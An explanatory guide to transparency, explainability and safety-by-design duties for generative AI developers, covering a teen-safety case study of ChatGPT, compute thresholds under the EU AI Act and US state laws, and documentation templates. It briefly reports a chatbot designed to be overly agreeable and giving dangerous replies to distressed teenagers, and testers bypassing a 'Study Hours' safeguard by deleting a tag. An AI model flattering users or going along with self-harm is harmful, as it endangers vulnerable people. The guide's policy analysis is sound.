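# Transparency, Explainability and Safety by Design: What Developers of Generative AI Models Must Do

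## What transparency, explainability and safety by design ask of a developer

Generative AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. A model's developer is the organisation that trains and releases it. Governments, customers and researchers now expect three things of developers. Transparency means disclosing how the developer built and tested the model. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why the model produced an output. Safety by design means preventing foreseeable harm through choices about data, training, testing and product design.

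People often treat these as a single virtue. They are separate jobs, and a developer can do one of them well and another badly.

### How a generative model is made

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A generative model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, which developers call weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, adjusting them a little each time the model makes a mistake. Engineers therefore cannot trace a bad answer to a line of code, which is much of why these models are hard to explain.

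The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean this data by removing duplicates and some harmful material. They can also remove private information or dangerous technical knowledge. In the next stage, pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little refinement.

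Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples from one field, such as X-ray images. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. They can judge outputs by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by checking whether the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so they usually know a good deal about a model's weak points before anyone outside has used it.

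The fourth stage turns the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters on what goes in and out. The distinction matters a lot for safety because the filters belong to the system, and somebody who gets hold of the bare model does not get them. The fifth stage is release. The developer may offer the model through an app, through a programming interface that other companies' software can call, or as weights that anyone can download and the developer can never recall. After release the developer monitors use and keeps updating the system, so a description that was accurate at launch can go out of date.

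### Who is involved

European law defines the parties most explicitly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the EU AI Act's definitions online, uses "provider" for a body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. "Provider" is the EU's word for what this field otherwise calls a developer, but a firm can also become a provider by putting its brand on something that another firm built.

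A deployer is an organisation that uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own service or work. A school that gives its pupils a tutoring chatbot is a deployer, but a parent who uses it at home is only a user, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. Under the Act, the firm that built the tutoring product on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider" and counts as the provider of that product.

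An affected person may never use the technology. For example, a job applicant may never learn that a recruiter asked a chatbot to rank the applications. Regulators enforce the rules. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this for general-purpose models. In the United States, state attorneys general have often done it. An auditor is an outside party that compares a developer's conduct with stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

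One organisation can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, so it can't blame another company if the product fails. The school's tutoring chatbot involves a chain of at least three organisations, and what each one knows depends on what the one before it disclosed.

### One conversation, three questions

Suppose that a teenager in distress confides in a chatbot, and the chatbot replies with dangerous advice.

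Someone investigating transparency would want to know what the developer knew and published, including whether it had tested the model on accounts registered to minors, how often the model failed, and whether a parent could have found the failure rate.

Someone investigating explainability would want to know why the system gave this reply in this conversation. The system may have taken the teenager for an adult and so never turned on its protections for minors. A filter may have missed the message. Or the training may be at fault. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports the view that a model trained to be helpful will usually agree with the user, which goes wrong when the user's goal is self-harm. Each cause needs a different fix, so a plausible guess is not enough.

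Safety by design concerns the earlier choices that should have prevented the reply, or at least brought an adult into the conversation. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers placing safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. A dangerous reply that reaches a teenager has got past all of these safeguards.

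The case resembles real litigation. On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company failed to adequately disclose known risks, a complaint about transparency. They also allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and stay longer, a complaint about design. A court could accept either allegation and reject the other. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into the product and would keep improving them.

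In August 2026 OpenAI launched settings, filters and interface features to protect ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports the results of more than 4,000 test prompts, about half run before the launch and half after. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged necessary. The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, but the finding on missed referrals does not depend on that comparison.

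The result on parental alerts bears on all three duties. If a parent's account is linked to a teenager's, OpenAI offers to alert the parent when the teenager's conversation suggests serious danger. The testers set up more than a dozen newly linked accounts and explicitly disclosed a crisis on each, continuing for up to an hour on some, but received no alert. Over weeks of broader testing, they received four. They could not see the mechanism, but inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of a message. When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it told them that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It has since added this to its help page.

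Some of the test accounts fell short of three hours and others passed it, so the new fact explains at most part of the result. An alert that may not work on the first evening is a poorly designed safeguard. The lack of transparency looks worse, because a parent relying on the feature needed to know about the delay and had no obvious way to find out.

### Meeting one duty without the others

The same assessment gives a clear example of good disclosure with poor protection. Parents can set "Study Hours", during which a teenager's new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The feature works by putting a short tag in front of each message. A teenager can delete the tag, and when the testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI's help page accurately describes the feature as a choice of when new chats *start* in the tutoring mode. The disclosure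 is correct and the failure is easy to explain, but a teenager can still get ChatGPT to do their homework.

A safeguard can also be useful without an explanation. In the tests, ChatGPT kept refusing to take part in explicit sexual roleplay, and a parent benefits from that even if no one explains how the refusal works.

A developer could go much further than OpenAI and publish its data sources, its test results and every known failure rate, and still be unable to explain why its model gave a particular reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood, even by the people who build them, and documentation can only pass on what the developer knows. An explanation also protects no one until somebody acts on it. If a developer traces a dangerous reply to training that made the model too agreeable, it still has to change the training.

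NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, similarly says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. This seems the right way to relate the duties. Disclosure does not make a model safe, but without it outsiders have to take the developer's word that the safeguards work.

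What a developer discloses also matters. In its launch announcement, *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI commits to "be transparent about how our systems should behave". It had already published such rules in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which sets out how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Published rules are useful because testers can check the product against them. But they only state what the developer intends, and parents and regulators also need measurements of how the system behaves.

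Inconsistent terminology makes all this harder. Researchers generally use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internals. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, which is nearly the reverse of the usage here, where "explainability" covers the why. In *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use*, Smith describes interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of more than 300, who wanted standard definitions and did not have them. Smith lists explainability as one part of transparency, while Australia's online safety regulator makes transparency one of the three principles of safety by design. Anyone comparing two developers' promises should check how each developer defines these terms.

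Another difficulty with safety by design is deciding which harms are foreseeable. *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World* (Howell, 2026) questions whether the approach can work, since it requires a company to anticipate harms before they happen. The doubt has some force for a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone. *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (Partnership on AI, 2026), which draws on a workshop with AI companies and clinicians, notes that any assessment of a person's suicide risk has low predictive power and that privacy limits what a company can look at. These limits are a good reason not to expect a chatbot to identify every teenager at risk, but a much weaker excuse for missing an explicit disclosure, since companies have known for years that some users will make one.

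### Who needs to know what

An instruction to disclose is incomplete unless it specifies the audience. The public, deployers, regulators and auditors make different decisions, so a document that suits one may be useless to another.

A parent deciding whether to allow a product needs a short, plain statement of what it does badly. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new teen version of ChatGPT did not act very differently from the old one and that this would not be apparent to a parent. A deployer, such as a school, has to decide whether a model suits a particular job and which safeguards to add. It needs to know which uses the developer tested, which uses the developer advises against, and whether the model does worse with some groups of pupils.

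To decide whether a company has obeyed the law, regulators often need material that the company would never publish. When the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025, it questioned OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and others directly about their child and teen safety practices. Auditors need records of tests and internal decisions, and perhaps access to the model itself. A polished summary is not enough, because checking that summary is part of the auditor's job.

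Developers have decent reasons not to disclose everything to everyone. Some of it is a trade secret, and a precise description of a filter would help people get around it. But the public can end up with the least information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations and found that voluntary commitments and recent laws are moving towards non-public disclosure. People outside the companies now know more about how others use AI, but they still do not know how common the harms are. The child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* differed in their enthusiasm for ChatGPT's teen mode, but all wanted extensive independent testing first, and they pressed OpenAI to be more open about how its safety mechanisms work.

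### From model cards to binding law

The standard form of disclosure began as a proposal by a group of mostly Google researchers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, suggested that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for, what it is not for, how its makers tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. The researchers were responding to failures found only after release, such as commercial face recognition that did worse on darker-skinned women. Their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Two pages may be enough for a tool with one job, but the public reports that developers now issue for large general-purpose models, often called system cards, grew out of model cards and are much longer.

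Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use model cards to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than it serves affected people.

Safety by design developed separately and was first applied to online platforms. Australia's eSafety Commissioner began work on it in 2018, and the resulting *Safety by Design Principles* (2019) told companies to assess and reduce harms before launching a feature, rather than adding protections after users had been harmed. The principles also called for the safest settings to be on by default and stated that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user. In eSafety's *Safety by Design*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compares the idea to seat belts, which drivers now take for granted but campaigners had to fight for.

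Neither proposal was binding, and nor were the promises that followed the release of ChatGPT. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima process the same year. According to IBM's *What is AI transparency?*, it has 11 principles, several of which encourage transparency reports and information-sharing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are a developer's rules for deciding which risks to test for and what to do about the results.

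The promises had some effect. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But disclosure about the models themselves declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, gave an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. The index covers a different set of companies each year, which could account for some of the fall, but among the six companies scored every time, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its public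 commitments.

Governments introduced binding rules while those scores were falling. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). The EU has since amended the Act, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces a consolidated text of 27 July 2026. California and New York also passed laws for the largest models.

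The eight states that sued OpenAI relied on consumer protection law rather than any of these. They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company would rather work with the states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

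## Working out which legal duties apply to a model

No statute yet applies to the entire industry. A developer that offers a large model in both Europe and the United States has to check at least four: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four classify models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them. Their thresholds differ by a factor of up to a thousand, so a developer can have extensive duties for a model in Europe and none for the same model under the state laws.

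Six facts usually determine which legal duties apply: whether the model is a general-purpose or frontier model, who counts as its developer, how large that company is, where it offers the model, whether it has released the weights, and when it released the model.

The AI Act also regulates finished products, whatever their training compute, so some of its rules can still apply to a small model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, bans systems, including small image generators, that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the developer has adequate safeguards.

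### Is it a general-purpose or frontier model?

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its breadth, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a numerical indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn a text request into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on a large amount of data. According to PPC Land, training the eight reference models in the guidelines took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

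Whether a model is general-purpose still depends on the range of tasks it can perform. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that departs from them needs a good reason.

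The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so notification may be due before training starts. The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it.

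A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so should not count. The developer must prove this, and the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The state laws set a much higher compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this figure matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked.

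### Estimating the training compute

For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the figure from two numbers:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) that the network processes during training, including repeats. For each token, the network does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

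Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only about an eighth of the state threshold. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both.

Each example exceeds its threshold by only 20%, a narrow margin for such a rough formula. The Commission's guidelines also describe an estimate based on hardware, which is a useful check. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it, would take about 35 days to perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

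The formula fails in three common situations, and the errors are large enough to change the answer.

A sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. If the 500-billion-parameter model used only 50 billion per token, the estimate would fall from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^25, and the state laws would no longer cover the model.

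Reinforcement learning causes an error in the opposite direction. The model generates many attempts at a task and the developer may train on only a few, but every token generated takes about two operations per parameter. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten, and the attempts are of similar length, each token it trains on takes about 26 operations per parameter (20 to generate ten tokens and six to train on one). A developer that counts only the six training operations would report less than a quarter of the total.

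When a model trains on synthetic data, much of the computing may happen in the model that generated the data. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But if a 500-billion-parameter model generated five trillion of those tokens, that took another 5 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The state laws explicitly include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but do not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear how much of that computing belongs in a state-law estimate.

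### Who counts as the developer?

Under the AI Act, the developer is usually the person or company whose name is on the model. A website does not become the developer merely by hosting the model file.

Fine-tuning is harder, because thousands of firms adapt models that others trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a new provider only if the change is significant. The indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes 3 × 10^23 operations, or 2.5% of the original compute. To pass one third, the firm would need almost seven trillion tokens. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission therefore expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

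If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations and is therefore below the systemic-risk line. Fine-tuning it on 500 billion tokens takes 2.1 × 10^23 operations, which is only about 3% of the original compute but more than six times the substitute threshold. Whether the firm becomes a provider can therefore depend on whether the original developer published its training figures, so anyone planning a large fine-tuning job should ask for them.

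A firm that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used to make them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the firm also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

California and New York have no one-third rule. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". New York uses the same definition. A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore does not appear to become a frontier developer. Further training by the original developer does count, so a model that starts at 9.5 × 10^25 operations can later become a frontier model.

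### How large is the company, and where does it offer the model?

In the three states, a developer's duties depend heavily on company size, whereas the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of size. Every frontier developer in those states must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company can become "large" on 1 January without having trained a new model.

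New York's original bill covered models with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the deal that replaced this spending test with the $500 million revenue requirement.

The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer supplies on the EU market in the course of business, and a developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that sells its model only outside the EU is still responsible if a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out use on the EU market, the customer becomes the provider of the model instead.

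The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that put the RAISE Act into its final form, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, but exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no comparable clause on territory. A company that offers a model throughout the United States should assume that all three state laws apply.

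### Are the weights open?

A developer that releases its model's weights is partly exempt from the rules in Europe. It does not have to write technical documentation for regulators and downstream firms, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because open weights reveal little about either.

The exemption's conditions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish information about the model's architecture and use. Licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users, do not qualify. Offering the model only on the developer's own website, with advertising, counts as charging for it. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, so the 100-billion-parameter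 example would need full documentation even if its developer gave it away.

None of the three state laws exempts open weights. They define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, which fits an open release.

### When did the developer release it?

If a general-purpose model was already on the EU market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, Article 111 of the AI Act gives its developer until 2 August 2027 to comply. The original timetable in *Article 113, EU AI Act* delayed fines for all developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the Commission can now impose them. The Omnibus mainly changed other deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems, a category of sensitive products, to 2027 and 2028. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Omnibus rolled back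 nothing already in force.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits start on 1 January 2028, and the rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists transparency reports and incident reports in the same sentence as the 2028 date, so a developer that relied on it could start reporting a year late.

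| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | General-purpose models; indicator is more than 10^23 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| **Who has extra duties** | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
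| **Open-weight exemption** | Partial; none for systemic risk | None | None | None |
| **Main dates** | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

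The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the Act. New York and Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement identifying itself and its owners.

The EU's maximum penalties can be far larger than the states'. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $1.5 billion, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million. SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and an analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue must publish transparency reports but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

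### Federal law and other countries

The United States has no federal statute of this kind, and the administration has opposed the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal those laws, so developers still have to comply with them unless a court or Congress overrides them.

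A second order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but events that month cast doubt on how voluntary the framework is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, which seems fair. A developer planning a release has to allow for government objections, even though no statute specifies what would resolve them.

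Congress may settle the conflict with the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. As described, it most obviously threatens laws like SB 53 and probably would not affect general consumer protection law, which the eight states used against OpenAI. Meanwhile, one of California's new bills, AB 1, would let the state suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency.

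Whether China's rules apply depends more on the service than on training compute. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator if their service could influence public opinion. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the American state laws do.

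### Do the thresholds pick out the right models?

The main argument for using compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. The Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate. Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. SB 53 states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

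The objection is that neither number measures danger, and lawmakers largely concede this. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy", and California's lawmakers warn in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. It also still covers models that were impressive when legislators set it but no longer are.

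Revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending on compute, which was New York's original test. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and still avoid the large-developer duties, even though the original test would have covered it.

The state laws also cover a narrow range of harms. They define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager falls outside this definition, even if it does so in a thousand separate conversations, because the definition counts only harm from one incident.

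Compute still seems a sensible way to decide which developers must examine their models closely, provided that regulators can correct misclassifications. The EU's arrangement is better than California's because the Commission can change the threshold, designate a model below it or exempt one above it. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

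## Writing the model's documentation and public report

A developer that releases a frontier model in both Europe and California has to write a technical file and a public report. The EU mainly requires the file, which regulators and business customers can see but the public usually can't. California requires the public report, which can be very short. Much of what outsiders know about the leading models comes from system cards, and developers largely decide what goes into those.

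### The EU's documentation form

The standard template for the technical file is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign have the same duties under the Act but must show compliance in another way.

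Boxes beside each entry show who should receive it. Downstream providers, the firms that build products on the model, should get their entries without having to ask. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only entries strictly necessary for the task.

| Group | What downstream providers receive | What only authorities can request |
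|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Developer's legal name, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it was adapted from | Evidence that a copy is authentic, such as a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) |
| **Architecture** | General type of architecture, kinds of input and output, number of parameters as a range | Main design choices and the reasons for them; the AI Office also gets the parameter count to two significant figures |
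| **Distribution** | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence, any code or data that comes with it | Every channel used in the EU, the level of access each one gives, and a link to the licence |
| **Use** | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of product, integration instructions, required hardware and software | Nothing further |
| **Training process** | Nothing | Training stages, what the developer optimised the model for, and why it made its key choices |
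| **Data** | Kinds of data, broad categories of source, a general account of cleaning and processing | How the developer obtained the data, how much there was, its languages and subjects, and checks for illegal material and bias |
| **Compute** | Nothing | Training time, number of operations, and how the developer measured or estimated them |
| **Energy** | Nothing | Energy used in training, computation needed for a benchmark task, and the methods of measurement |

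Filling in the form is less work than it may look from the table. The recommended lengths for its written answers add up to about 3,000 words, and many of the other entries are dates, numbers or tick boxes.

How precisely a developer reports some figures depends on who receives them. The AI Office gets training compute to two significant figures, and national authorities get only the order of magnitude. Downstream providers get no figure, even though a firm planning a large fine-tuning job may need one. Such a firm's remedy is a commitment in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) to give downstream providers any further information they need to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The commitment is subject to trade secrets, so a developer might still refuse.

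A more serious gap is that the form has no field for test results. A firm building a tutoring chatbot learns from the form which uses the developer allows and what kinds of data went into the model, but not how often the model gives wrong answers or mishandles a message about self-harm. The firm can use the same 14-day procedure to ask about the model's capabilities and limitations, if it knows what to ask. Developers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluations under a separate chapter of the code. The form has no column for the school that buys the finished chatbot, and the school depends on whatever the firm passes on.

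The developer must complete the documentation by the time it puts the model on the EU market, and must keep it up to date. It must also keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, which makes it possible to check later what the developer had recorded when a customer relied on the model.

Almost none of the model's documentation has to be public. The code requires signatories to publish contact details for requests, but only encourages them to consider publishing the rest. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

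### Three entries, done badly and well

Suppose that the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section is writing its documentation. All the entries below are invented. For intended uses, it might write:

> A powerful general assistant for productivity, creativity and learning.

That describes nearly every chatbot on the market. This is more useful:

> This model is for drafting, summarising and translating business documents in English, French and German, and for answering questions from documents that the user supplies. It is not for ranking job applicants, marking pupils' work or unsupervised conversation with under-18s. We have not tested it in other languages.

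Customers need to know both the intended and the restricted uses, but the EU form lets developers describe only one, so a list of attractive uses with no warnings would satisfy it.

For training compute, a weak entry would be:

> About 10^25 operations, estimated by standard methods.

This could mean 9 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25, which fall on opposite sides of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A better entry shows the arithmetic:

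> Training used 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Pretraining took 1.2 × 10^25 (6ND, with N = 10^11 parameters and D = 2 × 10^13 tokens). Reinforcement learning added 5 × 10^23, including attempts that we generated and discarded. A separate estimate from chip-hours gave 1.4 × 10^25.

Anyone can redo the sum, and can see that the developer counted the discarded attempts.

For an evaluation result, developers often publish something like this:

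> The model responds safely to 95% of messages about self-harm.

The reader doesn't know which version the developer tested, whether the product's filters were on, what counted as safe, who judged the replies or how many messages there were. The number of messages matters a great deal. If 19 of 20 replies were safe, a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 76% to 99%. If 380 of 400 were safe, it runs from 92% to 97%. The headline figure is the same, but the smaller test can't rule out a model that fails almost one time in four. A good entry would be:

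> We tested version 2.1, with input and output filters on, from 3 to 7 November 2026. Six clinicians wrote 400 single messages in English, which were kept out of the training data, and the model replied once to each. Two clinicians judged every reply against a published standard. They agreed on 93%, and a third settled the rest. Of the 400 replies, 380 met the standard (95%; confidence interval 92–97%). Of 100 longer conversations, each with at least 20 messages, 81 met it (confidence interval 72–87%).

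The public report should include the result for longer conversations, even if the developer is tempted to leave it out, because they are closer to how a distressed teenager uses a chatbot. The confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so the true failure rate could lie well outside them if real users write very differently from clinicians.

### California's public report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

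The information that a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must publish could fit on one page and includes no test results. Such a developer can therefore comply by publishing less than Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a smile detector.

Large frontier developers must also include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, describe how involved outside evaluators were, and report what they did to follow their own safety framework. These additions are the valuable part of the report, but they cover only risks that meet the law's narrow definition of catastrophe, so a developer could comply without reporting how often its model mishandles messages about self-harm.

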